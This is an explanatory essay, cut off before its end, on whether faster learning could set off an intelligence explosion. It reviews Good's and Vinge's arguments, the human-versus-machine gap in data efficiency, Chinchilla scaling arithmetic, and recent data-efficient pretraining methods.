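# Could faster learning, by machines or by augmented people, speed up progress and set off an intelligence explosion?

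## What does it mean to learn faster, and why might it change the pace of progress?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which progress keeps accelerating because each improvement helps to produce the next. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s about machines that design better machines, and most writers since have also thought mainly of artificial intelligence. In one variant, the process begins with learning. If machines or people could pick up knowledge and skills much faster than they do now, research would presumably speed up, and some of that research would be about learning, so better methods of learning would help to find still better ones.

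Learning faster can mean taking less time, needing less practice or, for machines, using less computation. A student who doubles their daily hours can finish a two-year course in one year, but still does every exercise. Another student might need only half the exercises to learn the same material. With machines, engineers often reduce one of these quantities by increasing another.

### How a language model learns

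Much of the evidence on how fast machines learn comes from large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next.

Developers start with pretraining. In each step, a computer takes a batch of tokens from a huge store of text, checks how much probability the model gave to the tokens that followed, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. The loss measures the remaining error, and an epoch is one full pass through the text.

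For a sense of scale, *Adaptive Batch Size Schedules for Distributed Training of Language Models* (2024) reports that the largest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, mostly in batches of 16 million. That works out to roughly a million steps. A common rule of thumb puts training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, at six operations per parameter per token, or about 4 × 10²⁵ operations for this model.

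Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, such as maths or programming problems, and training makes attempts that score well more likely. Much of the training data comes from the model's own attempts, so developers use computing power to generate it instead of collecting it from the web. This makes "more data" harder to distinguish from "more computing" than it is in pretraining.

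The learning method is the whole procedure that turns experience into skill. It is distinct from the trained model it produces, and a developer can improve it without adding training text or chips.

### Less data, less computing, less time

We can compare two learners by what each needs to reach the same level of skill, such as a certain loss on text a model has never seen. The more sample-efficient learner needs less data or practice, and the more algorithmically efficient one needs less training compute. Calendar time is how long a learner takes to reach that level.

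The choice of batch size shows how these come apart. A bigger batch gives a more reliable direction for each step, so training needs fewer steps, and with enough chips working side by side a big step takes no longer than a small one. But past a certain point the extra tokens in a batch mostly repeat what the others have already contributed. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the exchange with a simple curve. If D_min is the smallest number of tokens that can reach the target and B_crit is a "critical" batch size, then a batch of size B needs

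D = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

tokens, and the number of steps is D divided by B. Take a made-up model with one billion parameters, a D_min of 80 billion tokens and a critical batch size of 4 million. Suppose that its owner adds chips in proportion to the batch, so that every step lasts one second. All three runs below end at the same loss.

| Batch size (tokens) | Tokens needed | Training compute (operations) | Steps | Calendar time |
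|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ | 100,000 | 28 hours |
| 4 million | 160 billion | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 40,000 | 11 hours |
| 16 million | 400 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 25,000 | 7 hours |

The second run is 2.5 times as fast as the first, but it uses 1.6 times as much data and computing. The model therefore learns faster as measured by time but more slowly as measured by data or computing. The third run uses four times as many chips as the second and saves only four more hours. The numbers are invented, but Bergsma and colleagues found that the curve fitted their training runs well, except at very small batch sizes. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also describes savings that shrink beyond the critical batch size.

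Developers can also do the reverse and use more computation to learn from less data. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) used only 100 million tokens of web text. Its baseline averaged the predictions of eight models, each trained for 32 epochs, and did as well as a reference recipe would have done with about ten times as much text. The baseline was therefore about ten times as sample-efficient, but its models processed 25.6 billion tokens, counting repeats, where the reference recipe would have needed about one billion. The paper's improved method reached the same loss in about 56 epochs in total, or 5.6 billion tokens. That is a real improvement in the learning method, but it still takes far more computation than ordinary training on plentiful text, and the experiment was tiny compared with training a commercial model.

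The exchange can still be worth making. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the stock of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing used for pretraining grows fourfold a year. The kind of efficiency a developer cares about depends on whether text or computing runs short first, so *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) treats data-limited and compute-limited training as separate cases.

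Some gains come without a trade-off. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, people race to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight chips of a fixed type. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 successive records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43. The chips stayed the same, so the speedup came from better methods and code. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, most of the time saved came from doing less calculation.

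Other headline figures combine more factors. According to a comparison by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, reproduced in Willison (2026), OpenAI needed 168 hours and about $43,000 to train its model GPT-2 in 2019, while by January 2026 a better score took about three hours and $73. The cost fell about 600-fold, but the chips and their rental price had also changed, so this figure does not measure improvements in learning alone. Even careful estimates of the gains since 2019 can differ widely when they measure different things. METR cites one estimate of about a 707-fold improvement in training time on fixed hardware and another of about a 75-fold improvement in cost.

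For people, data corresponds roughly to lessons and practice, and calendar time means the same thing as it does for machines. It's much less clear what would correspond to training compute, since a person can put in more hours but can't add a second brain. Claims about augmentation (teaching tools, drugs, devices or genetic means that raise a person's ability to learn or think) are therefore usually about how much practice or how many years learning takes.

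### Good's machine

The classic argument for an intelligence explosion starts from intellectual ability rather than learning. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. In his view, the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

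This short argument relies mostly on its definition, since a machine that beats everyone at everything will also beat everyone at machine design. It doesn't follow that the next machine will be *much* better, that it will arrive quickly, or that the one after it will arrive more quickly still. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that Good only implies the repetition, in which each system builds the next. Ord also allows for cases where such a loop merely multiplies the speed of progress, or where the gains soon fizzle out.

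Good briefly addressed how much ability extra resources would add when he answered a sceptic, B. V. Bowden. Bowden had said on British television that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, because it was easier to make human brains the usual way. Good replied that if such a machine were possible at all, it seemed "fairly probable" that twice the money would produce an ultraintelligent one. This is a strong assumption, and he gave no evidence for it.

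Learning plays a supporting role in the paper. Good expected the machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, perhaps linked by tiny radio transmitters, and to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. He wanted it to be good with ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it rapidly and it could later teach the instructor rapidly. The neural network was an excellent guess, but he also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, and no one did.

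Replacing design with learning changes Good's argument quite a bit. His machine is, by definition, already the world's best designer when the loop starts. A fast learner might only be fast at absorbing what others have worked out, and it would still have to discover something new.

### Vinge's people

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) extended the loop to include augmented people. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote the essay for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He expected such intelligence, however it arose, to speed up progress. He saw no reason why that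 progress wouldn't include the creation of still more intelligent beings "on a still-shorter time scale", a shortening of each round that Good had left out.

Vinge called the human route Intelligence Amplification and thought it was very likely the easier one, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". His proposals were mostly practical. He wanted human-computer teams in chess tournaments, network access that didn't tie people to a desk, better software for group work, and research on connecting nerves to electronics. A wilder proposal was to give developing animal embryos access to simulated neural structures.

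Hardly any of this would make a person *learn* faster. Most of it gives people better access to information or to each other, which Vinge counted as an increase in intelligence "in some sense". He says little about the biological route beyond listing it. So the essay is good evidence that people in 1993 took seriously the idea of augmented people developing ever better augmentations, but weak evidence that this would happen, since Vinge never explains how one generation of augmented people would produce a better augmentation for the next.

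Vinge also questioned whether speed alone is enough. He distinguished a mind like ours running faster ("weak superhumanity") from a better kind of mind, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's experience, would ever produce a human insight. He seems to have doubted it. If he was right, speeding up a mind without otherwise improving it might only lead it to make the same mistakes sooner.

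He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how a runaway might never start. If people couldn't automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, hardware improvement would level off.

### The argument in four premises

With learning in the central place, the argument needs four things to be true.

1. A method arrives that lets machines or people learn much faster than they do now.
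2. Faster learning raises the rate of discovery.
3. Part of the extra discovery goes into improving learning.
4. Those improvements outrun the growing difficulty of finding further ones.

If only the first two hold, the speed-up happens only once. If discovery runs three times as fast, work that would have taken thirty years takes ten, and the next thirty years' worth also takes ten. This could change the world a great deal, but the pace stays at its new level until somebody finds another method by the usual means.

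Even if discovery feeds back into learning, an explosion may not follow, because each gain may be harder to get than the last. Suppose the first new method doubles the speed of learning, and the faster learners then find a further 50%, then 25%, then 12.5%, and so on. The gains compound forever, but learning never reaches five times its original speed. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe the same possibility for AI research, where automation brings an initial speed-up but progress may slow again if the feedback loop is too weak.

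If all four premises hold, each doubling comes sooner than the one before, perhaps after two years, then eighteen months, then thirteen. The condition that Davidson and colleagues give is that doubling the input to the loop must more than double its output. For research this is a question about returns, that is, how many times research efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Above one, progress accelerates. (They use "intelligence explosion" somewhat more loosely, and would also allow it for a very large jump in speed with no acceleration afterwards. Under that usage a big enough one-off speed-up would qualify, which blurs the very distinction that the last premise is there to draw.)

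The source of the faster learning matters too. A company that buys four times as many chips may get its model sooner, as in the batch-size example, but it has to buy more chips for the next gain. A better learning method costs almost nothing to copy and can be used right away to train the next system. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the main delay in this software loop is about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model, whereas new chip factories take years to build. The calendar time training takes limits how soon the next round can start, while sample efficiency probably matters most for discovery in fields where examples are scarce and each one requires an experiment.

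In the early years, a one-off speed-up and the start of an explosion could look much the same, since both begin with a jump in the pace. The difference appears after the first method has delivered its gains, when the next improvement takes less time to arrive than the last one did if an explosion has begun, and more time if the speed-up was a one-off.

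## How much more data do machines need than people?

The first premise, that a much faster way of learning will arrive, is easier to believe if current methods leave a lot of room for improvement. The usual evidence that they do is that people learn to talk and drive from what looks like a tiny fraction of the data used to train machines.

### Two hundred million words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, a difference he calls close to a millionfold.

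The word count checks out: eighteen years at 15 waking hours a day is 98,550 hours, or 197 million words. The ratio is looser. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times as much as 200 million, Llama 3's 15 trillion is 75,000 times as much, and only a model trained on 200 trillion would reach the full million. (A word is usually slightly more than one token, which narrows the gap a little.)

Machines and people also end up with different skills, but sample efficiency only compares learners at the same level. The essayist Gwern points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that even a poor language model of 2024 knew far more, across all subjects, than any one person. Some of those trillions of tokens went toward that breadth.

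Patel has a better argument, which is about learning one new skill rather than a whole education. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. A pretrained model has read far more than a person has, yet AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, and the model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. The breadth of what models learn can't easily explain this. But Patel doesn't count how many examples a person and a model each need to reach the same standard in one skill, so we don't know how large this second gap is.

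Patel also compares how people and machines learn physical tasks. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm or humanoid by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work on their own. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if all 16 years of the teenager's life count as training, Patel estimates that Waymo's and Tesla's self-driving systems have used 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, or more.

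Samuel Knoche disputes such comparisons in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, and the mileages he gives allow a rough check. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers about 10 billion with the software steering under supervision. At an assumed 25 miles an hour, that is 8 million and 400 million hours. Sixteen years contain about 88,000 waking hours, so Tesla's total is about 4,600 times the teenager's waking life, in line with the estimate. Waymo's is only about 90 times, unless its billions of simulated miles count too. Neither figure measures how much driving the systems needed to learn, since the cars covered much of that distance after they could already drive.

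### What people already know

Knoche thinks that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. In his view, teenagers can learn to drive in 20 or 30 hours because they have already spent nearly two decades learning how objects move, what other people are likely to do and how to control a body. The lessons only adapt this knowledge to a car. A network that starts with random parameters has to learn all of it from driving data.

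Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such knowledge helps players. They built a small platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry-looking monster, fetches a key and reaches a door. They also made versions with the same layout and solution but different graphics. In one, plain coloured blocks replaced the objects. In another, the empty space had the same texture as the platforms and ladders, so players couldn't see where they could walk or climb. For each version, 120 new players recruited online tried to finish as fast as they could, with no instructions except to use the arrow keys.

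| What the version hid or changed | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| What each object is | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Where one can walk and climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| What each object is, with misleading pictures (ice cream for spikes) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Where one can walk and climb, and which surfaces are alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| What and where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
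| All the visual cues about objects | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, people wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues more than doubled the pay. Since play also stopped at 30 minutes, the true slowdown may be more than elevenfold.

The researchers compared people with a machine on a smaller game because the full one was too hard for the learning agents of the time. People needed about 3,000 key presses to finish the small game, and about 6,500 after the researchers replaced its pictures with uninformative textures. An agent that learned by trial and error, with a built-in reward for curiosity, needed about 4 million in both versions. Replacing the pictures cut the human advantage from roughly 1,300-fold to 600-fold.

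That leaves most of the gap in place, but the experiment left much of people's prior knowledge intact, such as that things fall, that the right arrow moves you right and that games have goals. When Dubey and colleagues also rotated gravity and scrambled the keys, they struggled to finish the game themselves, even though they had played hundreds of rounds of an earlier version. The agent's design also dated from 2017, and later agents such as Dreamer and EfficientZero, which practise inside a learned model of the game, need much less play. I would not use the experiment to measure how much of the gap prior knowledge explains, but it does show that a person's speed at a new task depends heavily on earlier learning.

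Prior knowledge can also mislead. In one tiny game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards, all 30 players walked straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Eyes, ears and genes

The 200 million words leave out everything a child sees, hears and touches. Knoche estimates that each of the million or so fibres in an optic nerve carries about 10 bits a second. If the second eye adds a fifth more information, and a child is awake for 200 million seconds by age 12, sight alone delivers about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of real information each, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, the child has had about 15 times as much data as a model trained on that text.

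Patel also counts the senses, but he puts the total at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. Even his upper range would be well below what a leading model reads. The two estimates differ so much because there is no agreed way to convert sight into an equivalent amount of text. Gwern thinks the raw bit rate means very little, since most of what reaches the eye is repetitive, as during an afternoon in front of a screen, and attempts to measure the content of a picture usually give a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

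Blind and deaf people offer a more direct test. If the amount of sensory data made people clever, those who miss a large part of it should be much less clever. Patel argues that they may lack skill with the missing sense but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Gwern agrees in part. He writes that deaf and blind people do worse on language tasks, but their ability to reason about new problems often remains normal. This is a good reason to doubt that the amount of sensory data explains the gap. It doesn't rule out a smaller role for the senses, because a blind child still touches, hears and moves through the same world, and a small amount of such experience might be enough.

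Patel goes further and says that deaf people who only sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. That claim is weaker because signing is also language, and he doesn't count how much of it a deaf child sees.

Evolution may have served as pretraining for humans. If so, a fair comparison would have to include hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and the human advantage would shrink or vanish. Patel replies that the genome is too small for this. He puts it at about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, whereas the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. The genome actually holds even less than he says, which strengthens his argument. DNA has four letters, so each of its 3 billion positions carries two bits, for a total of at most about 0.75 gigabytes.

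A file of that size can't list the strengths of 100 trillion connections between neurons. It can hold a wiring plan, a rule for adjusting connections, or a set of drives such as hunger and curiosity. Patel suspects that evolution found good settings and objectives for a learner that still does its learning within one lifetime, and Knoche also thinks innate drives are part of the explanation. If they're right, much of what we inherit is a learning method rather than a store of facts, and engineers could in principle find a similar one. But Knoche notes that evolution used whole lifetimes as single trials, so some parts may be hard to rediscover.

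### What a bigger network would save

A third explanation is that the brain is much larger than today's models, and larger networks generally learn more from each token. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, while a leading model has roughly 5 trillion parameters. Could scale alone make machines as sample-efficient as people?

The standard tool for this question comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the final loss:

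L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters and the third is the penalty for limited training. People call this the Chinchilla formula, after a model that the team built to test its conclusions. The original fit was

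L = 1.693 + 406.4 / N^0.3392 + 410.7 / D^0.2849.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that these constants fitted them badly. The original team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected version is

L = 1.817 + 482.0 / N^0.3478 + 2085.4 / D^0.3658.

Suppose a developer divides a fixed amount of training compute as well as possible between parameters and data. Compute is proportional to N × D, so a small percentage increase in N costs the same percentage of D. At the best split the gain from one cancels the loss from the other, which happens when

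α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β.

The parameter penalty is then β/α times the data penalty. Now let the number of parameters grow without limit. The parameter penalty disappears, and the data penalty can rise to (1 + β/α) times its old size before the loss is back where it was. The amount of data needed therefore falls by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

This factor is 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with the corrected ones. Patel rounds it to about 10. It is the same whatever budget the developer starts with.

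The Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. According to the corrected formula, an infinitely large model would have reached the same loss with about 190 billion tokens, which is still over 900 times the 200 million words an 18-year-old has encountered. A finite increase in size would save less data. If a synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is only 20 times the size of Patel's leading model. Making a model 20 times larger would cut the data needed to about a quarter but require about five times the training compute.

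The size explanation also fails under a newer formula. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that the Chinchilla formula is least accurate for very large models trained on little data and small ones trained on a lot, because it treats the two penalties as independent. They raise the sum of the penalties to a fitted power, which predicts losses more accurately. The calculation above stays the same, because equal loss still means an equal sum. With their constants, it gives savings of 2.6- to 8.6-fold.

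All these figures extrapolate a very long way. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports using the formula to divide a compute budget, but *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions of loss get worse the further they go beyond the runs used to fit it. A compute-optimal model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, while a brain gets about two millionths of a word per synapse. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because they did so poorly, and all five used less than half a token per parameter.

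The formula also covers only training in which the model sees each piece of text about once. Mandal and colleagues' small experiment instead used repeated passes and several models, and needed a tenth as much data. So I think the calculation shows that making present models bigger, while training them in the same way, won't close the gap, but it doesn't limit what other methods could do.

Model size may matter more for cars. The factor of 7 to 10 applies when the developer can choose the best size, but a car's computer restricts that choice. Knoche notes that Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for perhaps 32 billion heavily compressed parameters. When a model is much too small for its data, the parameter penalty dominates and extra data does little. If that penalty were five times the data penalty, the corrected formula implies that unlimited parameters would cut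 the data needed more than 130-fold. Nobody has shown that driving follows the same formula, but limited memory could explain a good part of the miles of training data that the cars need.

### Loss and skill

The calculation holds loss fixed, but loss is a strange way to compare a model with a person because it measures next-token prediction, which people never practise. *How does the human brain compare to deep learning on sample efficiency?*, a question posted on LessWrong, observes that even GPT-1, the very small first model in OpenAI's GPT series, apparently predicted the next token better than people do. Gwern makes the same point about GPT-2 and finds it puzzling, since neither model could do much that people find useful.

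People hear 200 million words and still predict text worse than a small network does, so by this measure they are the poorer learners. A sevenfold saving in data at equal loss could therefore be a larger or smaller saving at equal skill in, say, proving theorems, and we can't tell which from the formula.

A fair comparison would give both learners similar experience and then test a skill that both need. Gwern lists several attempts, including training language models on child-sized collections of text, and raising chicks in virtual reality and training networks on similar views. He concludes that networks do about as well as people or animals in these narrow comparisons. If so, it is unclear why that doesn't carry over to education as a whole.

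### Is there a better method to find?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025), who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, says he thinks there is an undiscovered kind of AI that is different from today's language models and much more powerful. Once someone discovers it, a small team with little computing power might build a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within weeks or months.

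In an exchange with Knoche, he agreed that it's unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving lessons with all of Waymo's data, because the teenager also has years of other experience. But he thinks no existing general-purpose learning algorithm would produce a good driver even if it were given 18 years' worth of video, books and virtual worlds to explore, followed by 30 hours at the wheel. If one could, he argues, the car companies would have taken that easier route. Since people do learn to drive this way, he concludes that the brain must be doing something we haven't worked out.

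Byrnes also doubts that size explains why people need less data. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* he estimates that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes. If he is right, counting each synapse as a parameter greatly overstates the brain's capacity, and a single gaming graphics card could probably run an AI with human-level ability. He bases this mostly on estimates of how much computation the brain does, and only a little on sample efficiency.

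One objection is that someone would already have found such a method, given the money at stake. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs like this are rare, but offers a few late discoveries as counterexamples, such as wheels on suitcases and a newly shaped baseball bat. These examples show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but they are weaker evidence that thousands of well-funded researchers could overlook one in a problem they are working on.

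Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, also holds that something basic is missing, but draws the opposite conclusion about timing. Bouchard lists data efficiency as one of six unsolved problems, which also include continual learning and reliability. On this view, human-level AI must wait for solutions to these problems, and it is hard to predict when basic research will produce them.

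Knoche rejects the shared premise. He accepts that a few ideas are missing, especially about how a machine could build a model of the world good enough to practise in, but he expects them to resemble existing techniques. He gives about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied real driving. Most of the ways he sees to learn more from each example use more computation per example, through simulated practice, replay of old experience or larger networks. He therefore sees little reason to expect human-level learning on a gaming graphics card.

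His factors are real, but I don't think they explain the whole gap. Very crudely, if prior knowledge accounts for a factor of ten, as in the video game, and size for another ten, as in the formula, together they explain a factor of 100. Llama 3's gap was 75,000. The remaining factor of 750 would have to come from the senses, breadth or a better method, and we have no good measurement of any of the three. Gwern gives a reason not to attribute all of it to method. Researchers have proposed many learning rules modelled on the brain, and none has beaten backpropagation, the standard way to work out how to adjust a network's parameters. He guesses that much larger networks, trained far more aggressively on small and varied collections of data, would learn more as people do.

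People reach general competence from a few hundred million words and an ordinary childhood, so it is possible to learn that way. This is much weaker evidence about how soon anyone will build a machine that does the same, or whether that machine would need less computing power than today's or much more.

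## Can machines be trained on much less data?

Until recently, developers could usually improve a model most cheaply by adding new text, which cost almost nothing, rather than by learning more from the text they already had. That is changing because the computing used for pretraining is growing much faster than the stock of text. Researchers now have several ways to learn more from limited data, though most of them need extra computation.

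### Reading the same text many times

The obvious way to train on less text is to reuse it. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), as summarised in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, found that up to four passes over the same text help almost as much as fresh text. After that, the benefit drops quickly.

Kim and colleagues asked how much a model could learn from repeated text with unlimited computing power. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens, roughly the number of words a person encounters by age 18. With the usual settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually led to overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed this by increasing weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step and makes memorising harder. The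 largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With enough weight decay, the loss fell steadily as models grew.

The team gained more by training several models that differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of the text, then averaging their predictions. This probably helps because each model picks up somewhat different patterns. Together, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each reached a loss that the tuned standard recipe would have needed 3.75 times as much text to match. Kim and colleagues also estimate that infinitely many infinitely large models would reduce the text needed by a factor of 5.17. That estimate deserves less trust than the measured 3.75 because it comes from fitting curves to the end points of other fitted curves.

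Using an ensemble takes a lot of computation, since every member has to process every question. To reduce this, the researchers had an ensemble of eight small models write text, then trained one small model on that text together with the original text. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage, so most of the extra computation happens during training rather than in later use.

Kim and colleagues report their largest data saving, 17.5-fold, in mathematics. They started from Llama 3.2, a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters. An ensemble of eight copies, each trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6% on three tests, while a single copy trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Part of that saving reflects better settings. Smaller batches alone raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the run on 73 billion tokens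 didn't get that improvement.

The research lab Q Labs has set up a contest for training models on limited data, which reverses the rules of the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited computing, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. In March 2026, a few weeks into the contest, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had achieved a tenfold saving in text.

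Mandal and colleagues then raised the figure to 12.9. Their method, q0, produces many models in one training run. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, rises and falls in cycles, and the program saves a copy of the model at the end of each fall. Raising the rate again moves the parameters away from where they had settled, so the next copy comes out different. After a warm-up, each new copy learns from all the probabilities the previous copy assigned, as well as from the actual next token. The program then uses a small held-out text to set each copy's weight in the final average.

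The last column below compares the number of tokens each run processed, counting repeats, with the number that ordinary single-pass training would need to reach the same loss.

| Run | Epochs, all models together | Saving in text | Tokens processed, relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate models | 256 | 10-fold | 26 times |
| q0 | 56 | 10-fold | 6 times |
| q0 | 256 | 12-fold | 21 times |
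| q0 | 960 | 12.9-fold | 74 times |

Going from 256 epochs to 960 took almost four times the computation but raised the data saving only from 12-fold to 12.9-fold. On three question-answering tests, the longest run's saving was about 16-fold, but this figure is very uncertain because the runs' scores were so close together.

Repeating data can also make training take longer. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that repetition works best with smaller batches than usual, and that cutting the documents into new sequences for each epoch also helps. Small batches probably help because their less reliable training steps make overfitting harder. But they also leave less work for chips to do in parallel, so a developer can't simply add more chips to meet a deadline.

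All of these experiments were small. When Kim and colleagues trained models from scratch, their largest collection had 1.6 billion tokens, about a nine-thousandth of Llama 3's. Their fitted curves suggest that the data saving would stay about the same with more text, though they call this analysis preliminary. If q0's 12.9-fold saving also held with more text, and still took 74 times the compute, pretraining compute would grow by that much in a little over three years at its current fourfold annual rate. Repetition could therefore keep models improving when text runs short, but it won't reduce the compute needed to train today's models.

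### New text from old

Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately and makes no direct use of the connections between documents on the same subject. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) tries to use these connections. The developers search the collection for pairs of similar documents and train a model to write one document of a pair when given the other. This model then writes new related documents for ones across the collection. From a recipe, for instance, it might produce a restaurant review or a short history of the dish. The developers train their main model on the original and new documents together.

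The test compared three models that processed the same number of tokens. One repeated the original text, another added the synthetic documents, and an "oracle" had access to 20 times as much unique real text. On average, the synthetic documents produced about 43% of the oracle's gain in question-answering accuracy, and up to about 60% in the best case. If accuracy rises by the same amount with every doubling of text, 43% of the gain is equivalent to having about 3.6 times as much text, and 60% to about six times.

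The longer runs are less encouraging. On held-out web text, the synthetic documents gave about half of the oracle's improvement at 200 billion tokens, but only a sixth at a trillion. By then the oracle's advantage had shrunk by almost nine tenths, so there was also much less improvement to recover.

The main training run takes no more computation than repetition does, but the search, the training of the writing model and the writing itself all add to the total. So this method also uses extra computation to save data, though probably less than training for hundreds of epochs does. The tests used models with 3 and 6 billion parameters and up to a trillion tokens. That is much closer to commercial practice than the Slowrun, but still a fifteenth of Llama 3's text and less than a sixtieth of its parameters.

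### Artificial worlds before language

Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on patterns that contain no language. The patterns came from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that each hold one of a few symbols. At every step, each cell takes a new symbol that depends on its neighbours, and all cells follow the same rule. In this study, a small neural network with random parameters supplies the rule, so each new network produces different patterns.

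Lee and colleagues ran many such worlds and used a file-compression program to discard those that were too simple. They turned the remaining grids into token sequences and had a language model predict them before it saw any text. To predict well, the model has to infer the hidden rule from the grids it has seen and apply it to the next one. The researchers hoped this skill would carry over to language.

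After a first stage of training on about 160 million automaton tokens, models seemed to learn from text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. For a model with 1.6 billion parameters, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 5.7% lower, a drop of about 0.06 in loss. A first stage on automata also worked better than a first stage on ten times as much ordinary web text. If these results held in general, the method would save both data and computing, which almost no other method here does.

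A later test gives good reason to doubt them. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* reproduced one of the experiments, with a model of 400 million parameters and about 9 billion tokens of text, and got a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. The researchers then changed only the spread of the random starting values of the model's token representations. This improved the model trained without automata by 9%, more than the automata had, and the difference between the two models disappeared. They didn't search again for the best amount of automaton training under the new setting, so this experiment alone isn't conclusive.

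But they also ran broader comparisons in which they did tune the amount. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, the automata still helped when they were given extra computing on top of the normal training, but with a billion tokens the benefit was gone. When the automata and text had to share a fixed computing budget, using the automata never beat spending the whole budget on text, even when only 100 million tokens of text were available and had to be reread. The largest such run trained a model with 881 million parameters on 50 billion tokens.

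One likely reason is that the model starts to lose its ability to predict the automata as soon as training on text begins. Mixing automata into every batch prevents this, but it brought no clear improvement on text either. The idea may still work, since Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) report better scores on some tests of skill at larger scales, though they claim no improvement in loss and kept the starting values fixed. For now, the 1.4- to 1.6-fold speedup seems largely due to a poorly tuned comparison.

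### Practising inside a learned model

A robot or a game-playing program gets its data by acting, which is often slow or expensive. The strongest results in this area come from programs that learn a model of their environment and then practise in it instead of in the real environment.

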